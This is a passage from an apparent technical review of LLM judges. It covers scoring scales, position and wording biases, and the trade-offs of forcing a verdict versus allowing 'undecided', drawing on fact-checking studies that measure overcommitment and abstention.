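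Instead, they propose pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a metric correctly orders or correctly ties. The first metric scores 93% and the second 60%. Tau-a suits checking a judge that must pick a winner, where an arbitrary choice between equally good answers does no harm. Pairwise accuracy is better for checking whether a judge recognises that two answers are equally good.

Tau-b has another problem when researchers calculate it for each prompt and then average the results. If the judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score, tau-b is undefined, and researchers usually leave that prompt out. Deutsch and colleagues greatly increased one metric's average correlation by sorting its scores into a few wide bands, because many of the difficult cases were then excluded.

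### The position of answers and score options

The tournament had the most effective levels in Gondara and colleagues' experiment, but its scores had only a weak correlation with GPT-4's (0.06 to 0.30). One reason was position bias, which the researchers call slot bias. To measure it, they ran 500 anchored comparisons per judge in both orders, with verdicts from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better". If q is the preference for the candidate answer and b is the preference for slot A, then:

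$$v_{\text{candidate in A}} = q + b, \qquad v_{\text{candidate in B}} = -q + b$$

Averaging the two verdicts gives b. A judge that returns "A slightly better" both times has q = 0 and b = 1, so its verdicts depend only on the slot. DeepSeek and Qwen slightly favoured slot B (b = −0.33 for both), while Nemotron strongly favoured slot A (+0.89). When the two answers were identical, DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie at least 95% of the time, while Nemotron did so only 42% of the time.

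In the tournament, whichever answer came first in the list always took slot A. On prompts with four answers, Nemotron therefore chose the first-listed one 67.5% of the time and DeepSeek the last-listed one 44.6%, compared with 25% if position had no effect, so many of the tournament's extra levels reflected list position. A fairer test would have judged each pair in both orders, and we can infer little from these results about how well a balanced tournament would do.

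A judge that rates a single answer can also have a position bias, because the prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open-weight judges the same five score descriptions in ten orders, arranged so that every score appeared equally often in every position. Without position bias, a judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position bias.

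Changing the number of options didn't remove the bias. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two. Averaging over several random orders worked about as well as the balanced design. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

Xu and colleagues also found that the top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts when they ranked answers using balanced orders instead of a single fixed order. Some of these changes probably come from ties. Repeating one order at temperature zero mostly gives the same whole-number score, while averaging over different orders gives fractional scores that can separate tied answers. This would help explain why the top answer often changed even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had little position bias.

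Individual scores also depend on the order in which the scale is listed. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) listed the scores from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5. GPT-4o changed 20% to 24% of its ratings, depending on the benchmark, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B changed 32% to 46%. These figures include changes that would have happened if the judge had repeated the task with the original order.

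Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, separated the effect of the numbers on a scale from the effect of their descriptions. They reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent, converted the scores back, and compared them with scores from an ordinary run. In 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, these scores disagreed more than those from two ordinary runs. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score in 97.7% of cases when an ordinary run was repeated, but in only 80.8% after reversal. For GPT-5.4, agreement fell from 86.2% to 81.9%. The numbers themselves evidently influence the rating.

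### Most levels or best agreement with people

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked which scale brings LLM judges' scores closest to human scores. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with an intraclass correlation, which is high only if the scores are similar in value as well as in order.

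Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805). The lead over 0 to 100 is small, and the best scale varied by task. The 0 to 10 scale did best on MT-Bench, which tests open-ended conversation, and 0 to 100 did best on a sentence-similarity benchmark. Each benchmark supplied 25 items, so these differences could easily change in a larger sample. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues cite the overall result as their reason for using a 0 to 5 scale in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). They found that showing a judge an earlier low score lowered its ratings.

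The study doesn't show that fewer levels are better, because raters could use fractions on every scale. A 3.7 out of 5 expresses the same grade as 74 out of 100. The scales differed in their range of numbers, and both people and models may place their grades differently on different ranges. In an extreme example from *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of its ratings on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, apparently because it treated the round number as the top. A 7.0 on that scale converts to only 80 on a 0 to 100 scale. Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer greatly reduced the problem on mathematics questions, but much less on open-ended ones.

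Extra levels can also record differences that aren't real. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), the ELITR-Bench study, which tested models on questions about meetings, found that GPT-4's ten-point scores separated only three groups when compared with human scores: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. A judge that picked whole numbers from 0 to 100 at random would have about 101 effective levels, but its scores would contain no useful information.

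Coarse scales can hide disagreement. Suppose a person gives two essays 72 and 78 out of 100, and a judge gives them 78 and 72. On a 1 to 5 scale, both might give each essay a 4. Their grades would then agree perfectly, but wouldn't show which essay either of them preferred. Conversely, a judge that scores every essay 15 points lower than a person does would pick the right winner every time, but all its grades would be wrong.

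Gondara and colleagues favoured 0 to 100 over 1 to 5 for ranking, while Li, Zhao and colleagues found that grades matched most closely on a 0 to 5 scale. The two studies measured different things and used different references, GPT-4 in the first and people in the second. For choosing the best of several answers, a finer scale is usually a sensible starting point because it leaves fewer ties to break at random. For a pass mark or a published grade, matching human scores on similar items matters more than the number of levels. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, can also make a 1 to 5 rating nearly continuous, which removes most ties without changing the scale in the judge's prompt.

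## What is gained and lost by forbidding "undecided"

The argument for forced choice has three premises. First, a judge that would answer "undecided" may still have a weak preference, and that preference may be right more often than chance. Second, offering "undecided" lets the judge avoid working out which side it favours. Third, judges differ in how uncertain they must be before they choose "undecided", which makes their verdicts hard to compare. If all three are true, removing the option gets more information from the same judge. Most of the research behind these premises is on people, and the evidence on LLM judges mainly concerns the first.

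### Weak preferences that turn out to be right

Peirce and Jastrow (1885), in *On Small Differences in Sensation*, tested whether some differences are too small for a person to sense. They took turns as the subject, with a weight pressing on one fingertip. Shuffled playing cards decided whether the weight became slightly heavier and then lighter again, or slightly lighter and then heavier again. The subject had to say which order had occurred and rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that he noticed no preference for either answer.

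Peirce was right on 62% of his 706 zero-confidence answers. Jastrow was right on 70% of 1,123 such answers, and on 67% of 1,560 in a later series with smaller differences in weight. Zero-confidence answers made up 57% to 93% of each series, so a "can't tell" option could have removed most of their data.

The experiment is limited as evidence about judges in two ways. Every trial had a right answer, so it can't show how forced choice affects items that have none. Peirce and Jastrow also recorded their confidence. Peirce was wrong on 38% of the answers he rated 0 for confidence but on only one of the 35 he rated 3, a difference that forced answers alone would have hidden.

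There is similar evidence for LLM judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied best-of-N selection, in which a program collects several answers to one prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. GPT-5 scored answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, on a scale of 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and about two-thirds of pairs tied. Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, choosing A, B or a tie, and checked both methods against the dataset's reference scores.

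| Result on the same 7,000 pairs | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when the judge picked a side | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with unresolved ties counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain over random selection | 21.1% | 61.2% |

On 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score, but the reference preferred one. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it picked one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% where the reference scores were close and 94.1% where they were far apart. Random choices would have been right half the time, so GPT-5 had a useful preference that its scores didn't show, even on the close pairs.

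However, this format still permitted ties. The gain came from switching from scores to comparisons, and forbidding ties would have forced a choice on only about 77 of the 3,662 pairs. Those pairs also exclude every case where the reference scores were equal, so the 78.5% doesn't measure how often GPT-5 saw a difference where there was none. In the study's main data, the reference scores were equal on 16.1% of pairs. GPT-5's tie rate of 3.9% may therefore be too low, although the two sets of pairs weren't the same.

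Comparing answers did not always work better than scoring them separately. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, Landesberg had the judge compare every pair. GPT-5 achieved 68.6% of the possible gain with pairwise comparison and 79.8% with separate scores, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% and 26.2%. These tests used only 40 and 100 prompts. Averaging five scores for each answer also revealed weak preferences while still allowing ties. On 500 prompts, it cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%.

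### Does "undecided" let a judge avoid effort?

Many survey researchers have recommended a "no opinion" option so that people without an opinion don't feel pressed to make one up. Others worry that it encourages satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of doing the work needed for the best one. A person who has an opinion but would have to think to report it can choose "no opinion" instead.

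Krosnick and colleagues (2002) ran nine experiments in three household surveys for *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. The "no opinion" option attracted people with the least education most strongly, and people chose it more often when they answered secretly. The education result fits satisficing, but on its own it could also mean that less educated people more often had no opinion to report.

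This premise may not carry over to LLM judges. A model doesn't get bored, though it can return a verdict without working through the evidence. If too little work were the main obstacle, more reasoning should help. Landesberg asked a judge to think step by step before scoring 300 prompts. The output grew from 6 tokens to 287, and accuracy fell from 39% to 35%. The test covered only one task and measured the accuracy of scores, not the use of an "undecided" label. Some judges rarely use that label even when they have it, as the next section shows. A developer who suspects a judge of choosing "undecided" to avoid working through the evidence can require an explanation before the verdict and keep the option.

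### Where each judge draws the line

The third premise comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to analyse experiments on hearing and vision. As Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, the theory separates an observer's ability to tell two cases apart from their readiness to say "yes". It treats the evidence each time as a single noisy number that tends to be higher when the signal is present. The observer says "yes" when the number exceeds a criterion, c.

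For a judge looking for rule violations, set the average evidence from a clean item to 0 and measure in standard deviations of the noise. The average evidence from a violation is then d′ ("d prime"), which expresses how well the judge can tell the two apart. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution:

$$\text{violations caught} = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad \text{clean items flagged} = \Phi(-c)$$

With d′ = 1, a judge with its criterion at 0.5 catches 69% of violations and flags 31% of clean items. Another judge with the same d′ and a criterion of 1.5 catches 31% and flags 7%. The two are equally good at telling violations from clean items, although the second looks much more lenient.

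Neither criterion is wrong in itself. Landy derives the best one from how common the signal is and what each mistake costs:

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{clean})}{P(\text{violation})} + \ln\frac{\text{value of being right on a clean item}}{\text{value of being right on a violation}}\right]$$

Here "value" means the advantage of a right verdict over a wrong one. If 10% of items are violations and the two values are equal, a judge with d′ = 1 should set its criterion at about 2.7. If being right on a violation is worth nine times as much, the two logarithms cancel and the best criterion is 0.5. A prompt that gives neither the violation rate nor the values leaves the criterion to the model.

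An "undecided" option adds another threshold. In the next table, a judge compares answers A and B. A is slightly better, so the net evidence for A averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge answers "undecided" whenever the evidence is closer to zero than the threshold.

| When the judge answers "undecided" | A (right) | B (wrong) | Undecided | Accuracy when it picks a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
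| Never (forced choice) | 69% | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| Evidence between −0.25 and 0.25 | 60% | 23% | 17% | 73% |
| Evidence between −1 and 1 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 82% |

All three rows describe the same ability, but the last looks best by accuracy and the first by number of right answers. Forced choice removes this difference by giving every judge the same coverage.

In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) derived the results to expect from yes-no and forced-choice experiments. In a two-alternative forced choice, the observer receives two items and must pick the one that contains the signal. An observer who favours neither position picks the item with the stronger evidence. The difference between two independent measurements has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so accuracy is Φ(d′/√2), which is 76% when d′ is 1 and does not depend on the criterion.

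A forced yes or no about a single item doesn't have this advantage. Dropping "undecided" removes one threshold, but the judge still needs a criterion to separate "yes" from "no". The third premise therefore supports forced comparisons much better than forced yes-or-no verdicts. The premise also requires that the judge not favour an option because of its position, and many LLM judges do.

### When the form of the question picks the side

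If the evidence doesn't favour either side, something else has to determine a forced answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured some of the possible influences by asking ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models about 20 moral dilemmas. The study covered 23 configurations, counting different reasoning settings, and about 1.35 million trials. The models answered moral questions rather than judging text, but their yes-or-no answers had the same form as many judges' verdicts.

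Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule. Huang asked the model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed that action. A consistent model that answers "yes" to one question should answer "no" to the other. On Huang's scale, 0 means no bias, +1 means always answering "yes" to both questions, and −1 means always answering "no" to both.

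Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". Huang also reversed the list, which separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. The word "no" accounted for −0.70, and a preference for the last option accounted for −0.21. This was the largest bias of its kind in the study, although Huang had fewer complete sets of answers for this configuration than planned.

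GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off seemed nearly unbiased on the same test, scoring −0.08, which was indistinguishable from zero. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, and varied which label meant which answer and which came first. With these labels, Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, scoring +0.42. Swapping the order of the options or the meaning of the labels can't remove this bias, because one of the answers always affirms the proposition.

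Reasoning reduced some of these biases. Turning on thinking moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's tendency to affirm fell to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting tested. But every configuration had at least one bias distinguishable from zero.

The biases were strongest where a model was nearly balanced between the two courses. Huang estimated each model's position on a dilemma, θ, from ratings on numerical scales, and modelled its forced answers with a logistic curve:

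$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here p is the probability of choosing a given course, m is the pull from the form of the question, and s describes how gradually p changes with θ. The pull favours the course in one version of the question (+) and opposes it in the other (−). With invented values of 0.2 for both m and s, a model that strongly favours the course (θ = 0.8) chooses it 99% of the time in one version and 95% in the other. A balanced model (θ = 0) chooses it 73% of the time in one and 27% in the other.

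This weakens the first premise. Forced choice is supposed to uncover weak preferences, but those are the preferences that wording and position can most easily override. A judge may lean slightly toward the right answer and still give the wrong one because of where "no" appears in the prompt.

But Huang's last experiment partly supports the premise. When the models could state a decision in their own words, 97.5% of 23,035 responses committed to one course, according to two judges from different model families. The decisions also agreed well with the numerical ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). So the models usually had a preference, and free text revealed it better than a forced yes or no. All 159 disagreements between the judges were about whether a response had chosen a course, not which one it had chosen, as the third premise would lead one to expect. Huang recommends keeping a category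 for responses that don't commit and passing them on for review.

### Earlier evidence from political questionnaires

Researchers had run into the same problem when they gave LLMs political questionnaires. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions and offers four answers, none of them neutral. Ten of the 12 earlier papers that gave LLMs the test used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four.

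Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without telling them that they had to choose. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a permitted answer, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so only 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six were refusals to answer.

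The researchers then tried four increasingly forceful instructions, the last of which warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models mostly complied, while the GPT-4 models almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt added threats. Which models appeared to have political opinions therefore depended on how forceful the instruction was.

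Small changes in wording also reversed some forced answers. Across ten versions of the opening question, Mistral 7B switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". The test didn't include unforced answers for comparison, so it doesn't show that forcing caused the reversals.

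These models are old, and their developers may have trained them to avoid giving political opinions. That could explain why they declined to answer so often, while Huang's newer models nearly always chose an answer. Huang also asked for a decision between two courses of action, which is easier to give than a personal opinion on taxation.

### A violation rate that the items don't support

Even a judge with no wording or position bias can produce a misleading total. In an invented example, a company wants to know how often its customer-service agents change an address without first checking the caller's identity. Of its 100 transcripts, 20 clearly show a violation and 50 clearly show that the agent followed the rule. The other 30 begin partway through the call, so the check may have happened before the transcript starts.

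A judge that can answer only "violation" or "pass" gets all 70 clear transcripts right. It treats a missing check as a violation in 24 of the 30 incomplete transcripts, so the company reports a violation rate of 44%. Another judge usually assumes the agent complied and marks only six of the 30 as violations, which gives a rate of 26%.

| Judge | Violation | Pass | Undecided | What the company can report |
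|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced, strict about missing checks | 44 | 56 | not allowed | 44% |
| Forced, lenient about missing checks | 26 | 74 | not allowed | 26% |
| Allowed to answer "undecided" | 20 | 50 | 30 | between 20% and 50% |

The transcripts show only that the violation rate is between 20%, if every incomplete call included a check, and 50%, if none did. Dropping the undecided transcripts would give 20 out of 70, or 29%, but this assumes that violations are as common in the incomplete calls as in the complete ones.

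Checking the judges against clear cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because both forced judges get every clear case right. If the company replaced the lenient judge with the strict one, the reported violation rate would rise from 26% to 44% with no change in its agents' behaviour. The schema is unsound for the 30 incomplete transcripts, in the sense used earlier, because it leaves out the correct label. If human raters are also forced to choose a verdict on these transcripts, their labels can hide the problem too, as a later section explains.

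A judge that overuses "undecided" does less damage here. If it also gave that label to ten of the clear violations, the company would report a range of 10% to 50%, which is less useful than 20% to 50% but still contains the true rate.

### When to force an answer

Forced choice makes most sense when each item has a right answer and someone has to act on the verdict. If a program must show a user one of two replies, a judge that is right 66% of the time on close pairs is better than a random pick. The judge should still see each pair in both orders, to expose any position bias.

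Whether the judge should take a side also depends on how harmful a mistake is. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and "undecided" scores 0. Taking a side raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% if a mistake loses as much as a right verdict earns, and 80% if it loses four times as much. At the 80% threshold, GPT-5's 66.3% on Landesberg's closest pairs would be too low, but its 94.1% on the clearest would be high enough.

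"Undecided" should be available when the evidence may be missing, when people will read the totals as facts about the items, or when someone can review the unclear cases. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* similarly argues that a "don't know" option should barely change the balance of support when people have plenty of information on an issue, but leaving it out can distort the result when information is scarce. A judge's information is the transcript or source document, so forbidding "undecided" can be harmless when that record is complete and misleading when it is partial.

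A schema can also include both kinds of answer, with one field for whether the evidence settles the item and another for which side the judge would pick if it had to. For the 30 incomplete transcripts, the first field would preserve the range of 20% to 50%, and the second would help a reviewer decide which calls to check first.

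## How judges use "undecided" when it is allowed

An "undecided" label helps only if the judge uses it for the right items. A judge overcommits when it takes a side but the correct label is an undecided one. It can also answer "undecided" when the evidence settles the matter. Studies from 2026 found both errors, sometimes in the same judges.

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) measured overcommitment in judges that check claims against evidence. The judges could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" (the evidence doesn't settle the claim either way) or "conflicting" (the evidence gives substantial support to both sides). Xu calls overcommitment on conflicting evidence "Cherry-pick Override", where the judge sees evidence for both sides but answers "supports" or "refutes". More evidence might settle a claim that has too little, but it won't correct this error, because the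 judge already had the evidence it needed.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but indicated that wearing an N-95 mask for a long time could be a problem for people with lung disease. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three judges returned "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96.

### How often judges took a side

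Xu's main test used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. The dataset labels 150 of them "conflicting", 35 "not enough evidence", 50 "supported" and 50 "refuted". Each judge received the evidence the dataset's annotators had collected, so if a judge overlooked one side, a failed search couldn't be the reason.

The panel's verdict was the majority vote of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The panel took a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%). Xu then tested four newer models as single judges, first with detailed instructions and then with neutral ones. The last two columns of the table show the results with the detailed instructions.

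| Judge | Took a side on conflicting claims, detailed instructions | Same, neutral instructions | Took a side on claims with not enough evidence | Right on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% | 68% |

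The detailed instructions strongly encouraged the conflict label. They listed four situations that call for it, told the judge not to reduce such a case to "refutes", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". The neutral instructions only named the four labels and briefly explained each. An intermediate version kept a full definition and the ban on reducing mixed cases to "refutes", but dropped the list and the examples. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well with this version as with the detailed one. The two open-weight judges did worse without the list and examples, with gpt-oss-120b taking a side on 61.7% of conflicting claims and Mistral Small 4 on 46.7%.

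Compared with the neutral instructions, the detailed ones also led the judges to return "conflicting" on an extra 2% to 15% of the claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted. (One passage in Xu's paper describes this as a decrease, but the results table and the description of the neutral test both indicate an increase.) In Xu's sample, the benefit outweighed these errors because more than half of the claims were conflicting. In AVeriTeC's full development set, only 38 of 500 claims are conflicting and 427 are supported or refuted. If GPT-5.6 Terra's rates held there, the detailed instructions would prevent about 13 overcommitments and add about 38 false conflict labels.

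Xu also tested a three-label version that, like a forced choice, left out the correct label for conflicting claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 took a side on 84.0% of these claims, and the panel on 88.7%. Adding a "conflicting" label reduced the panel's rate to 18.7%, but the prompt that added the label also encouraged judges to use it. The newer judges still took a side on about 60% of conflicting claims under neutral wording, so the instructions may have mattered more than the label itself.

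The judges also overcommitted on claims with too little evidence (fourth column of the table). The panel did so on six of 35, about the same rate as on conflicting claims. These rates are imprecise because there were only 35 claims, but the judges evidently overcommit on more than conflicting claims.

A second dataset, VitaminC-Mixed, has 250 claims, 100 of them labelled conflicting. These conflicts are artificial, made by joining a supporting and a refuting sentence from versions of a Wikipedia article before and after an edit. The four newer judges took a side on 24% to 38% of them. Three of the four overcommitted more often on claims with too little evidence. gpt-oss-120b, which had the highest rate on AVeriTeC, had the lowest on VitaminC-Mixed. Some of the conflicts may just be outdated facts, in which case siding with the later sentence would be reasonable.

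### Seeing a conflict and still taking a side

A judge might overcommit because it fails to detect the conflict, or because it detects the conflict and picks a side anyway. To find out which, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence in a fresh conversation, with no mention of verdicts or labels. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and required the judge to quote a passage for each.

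Xu set conditions in advance for trusting the answers. A judge had to say yes on at least 70% of the claims it had labelled conflicting, and on fewer than half of the one-sided claims it had got right. Its yes rate also had to be reliably higher on its overcommitments than on those one-sided claims. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met the conditions. The two open-weight judges said yes on only 56% and 54% of the claims they had labelled conflicting, so Xu drew no conclusion about those two judges.

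GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of its 44 overcommitments on conflicting claims (66%), and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45 (62%). They reported a conflict on only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly. So these two judges could usually find and quote both sides of the evidence, although their verdicts had mentioned only one.

The answers don't show that a judge had detected the conflict when it gave its verdict, because asking directly about conflict prompts the judge to look for it. The other third of the overcommitments may well be ordinary misreadings. A later section covers Xu's attempt to infer the judges' hesitation from token probabilities.

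### What the attempted remedies left

Xu tried several ways to reduce the panel's overcommitment. The table shows how often each set-up took a side on the 150 conflicting claims, and how often it gave the right verdict on the 100 supported or refuted ones.

| Set-up | Took a side on conflicting claims | Right on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels, majority vote | 88.7% | 95% |
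| Four labels, majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge votes for it | 10.0% | 67% |
| Verdict withheld below 0.90 mean confidence | 10.7% | 65% |
| Separate validator with a veto | 10.0% | 65% |
| Validator and confidence threshold together | 6.0% | 56% |

Majority voting overruled some correct votes. Complete voting records exist for 27 of the panel's 28 overcommitments. All three judges took the same side in 14 of them, and in the other 13, two judges outvoted one who chose an undecided label. For example, on the claim that waving the British flag will lead to arrest, one judge voted "conflicting" because flag displays are legally sensitive in Northern Ireland, but the other two voted "refutes". Letting a single "conflicting" vote decide the verdict nearly halved overcommitment but lost 11 correct verdicts on one-sided claims.

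A confidence threshold couldn't separate overcommitments from correct verdicts well, because the panel was almost as confident when it overcommitted (0.902 on average) as when it correctly took a side (0.933). At a threshold of 0.90, 16 of the 28 overcommitments still passed. A threshold of 0.95 would have stopped all but two, one of them the face-mask verdict at 0.96. General overconfidence doesn't explain this, because the panel's confidence matched its accuracy well on one-sided claims. The confidence score seems to reflect how strongly the judges favoured a side, which they can do even when the evidence points both ways.

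The validator was a separate call to Claude Haiku 4.5. It split each claim into parts and marked the evidence for each part as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. Basing the verdict on these marks alone lowered accuracy on one-sided claims to 39%. Xu therefore used the validator only to change a directional verdict to "conflicting" if any important part of the claim had mixed evidence. The validator flagged 13 of the 28 overcommitments, but also 21 of the 100 one-sided claims. In one case, the evidence overwhelmingly supported a claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for her gruelling workouts. The panel correctly returned "supports", but the validator overruled it because of a minor detail.

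Combining the veto with a confidence threshold gave the lowest overcommitment, but also the fewest correct verdicts on one-sided claims. When Xu compared the combination with a confidence threshold alone at similar coverage, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The two signals do contain different information, since together they ranked directional verdicts by risk of overcommitment better than confidence did alone. But there were too few claims for Xu to turn the better ranking into a reliably better threshold.

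The last remedy, decomposition, had each of the four newer judges list the supporting and refuting evidence, then give a verdict with that list in view. Overcommitment on conflicting claims fell from 48.3% to 38.9% for gpt-oss-120b, with no increase in false conflict labels. For GPT-5.6 Terra it fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, but false conflict labels on one-sided claims rose from 9% to 20%. In counts, Terra made 17 fewer overcommitments and gave 11 more false conflict labels. Much of its improvement therefore came from using "conflicting" more freely. Overcommitment fell from 30.2% to 22.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and did not improve for Mistral Small 4.

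The lists also support the result of the fresh-conversation test. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 conflicting claims after making its list, and for 18 of them the list included evidence against that side. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33, and its list included opposing evidence for 23 of them. A developer could have a program compare each list with the verdict and send these contradictory cases to a person, but the program would miss cases where the judge never noticed the opposing evidence.

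### How far the dataset's labels can be trusted

All of these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and "conflicting" is a hard label to apply. Its annotators agreed substantially on verdicts overall (a kappa of 0.619, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but the dataset's paper doesn't report agreement for each label. In the face-mask example, a person could reasonably answer "refutes", since the claim is about masks in general and the exception concerns a small group of patients.

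Xu planned an independent check by two people but completed only a trial round of 20 claims. The reviewers chose the same label for ten. One thought three claims should keep the conflict label and the other thought two should, but they picked none of the same claims. One person separately read the 20 claims without the evidence and found nine too vague to be definitely true or false. Some gave no time period, and others used words such as "unfair" without a standard for applying them.

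Twenty claims are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong. But the trial gives good reason not to assume that a judge that took a side on 30% of the claims labelled conflicting was wrong on all of them. The evidence that changing the instructions changed the judges' behaviour is stronger, because the same judges saw the same claims each time. Whether a given change was an improvement still depends on whether the labels are right.

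The service hosting a model can also affect its verdicts. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two services with the same prompt and claims, and the verdicts agreed on only 217 of 279 claims. The model overcommitted on 48.3% of conflicting claims on one service and 38.8% on the other. That difference could be due to chance, but a gap that large within one model makes small differences between judges hard to interpret.

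### "Not enough information" when the evidence is there

Other judges decline too often on the same dataset. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight judges on 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixing the annotators' evidence for each claim with passages written for other claims. A 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on only 156. The larger judges declined to take a side far more often and were no more accurate when they did take one, so their extra abstentions only reduced the number of correct verdicts.

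The researchers also tested a more elaborate procedure called a Tribunal. Two model roles propose quotations for and against the claim, and a third checks what each quotation establishes. A program then derives the verdict from the quotations that pass. The Tribunal gave no verdict on almost half of the claims and was right on 153 to 164, depending on which models filled the roles. Asking the small judge five times with the passages in different orders and taking the majority verdict got 196 right at a similar cost.

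When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotators' evidence and left only the unrelated passages, the judges and the Tribunal still took a side on 7% to 14% of the claims. The passages couldn't have justified these verdicts, though some may have been correct because a model can remember facts from its training. The same procedures also sometimes declined to take a side when they had the evidence, so simply making them more or less cautious would reduce one error while increasing the other.

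Both studies used AVeriTeC, but Xu's judges tended to overcommit, while Pavlíček and colleagues' larger judges tended to decline. The studies used different judges and prompts, and only Pavlíček and colleagues added unrelated passages, which could make good evidence seem weak. Xu's sample was mostly claims with conflicting evidence, which gave the judges many chances to overcommit and few to decline wrongly. Developers should therefore measure both errors on material similar to what their judge will evaluate in practice.

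Sometimes a rule, not the judge, produces the undecided verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues traced the errors of a fact-checking system built on a single 9-billion-parameter model. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the judge had received all the evidence it needed. The judge itself was undecided in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it chose "supported" or "refuted", but a programmed rule replaced its verdict.

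One such claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this and marked the relevant passage as refuting the claim, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program required at least one supporting passage for a "supported" verdict, found none, and changed the verdict to "not enough information". The rule caught a real contradiction, but it replaced one wrong label with another and made the judge's slip look like a lack of evidence.

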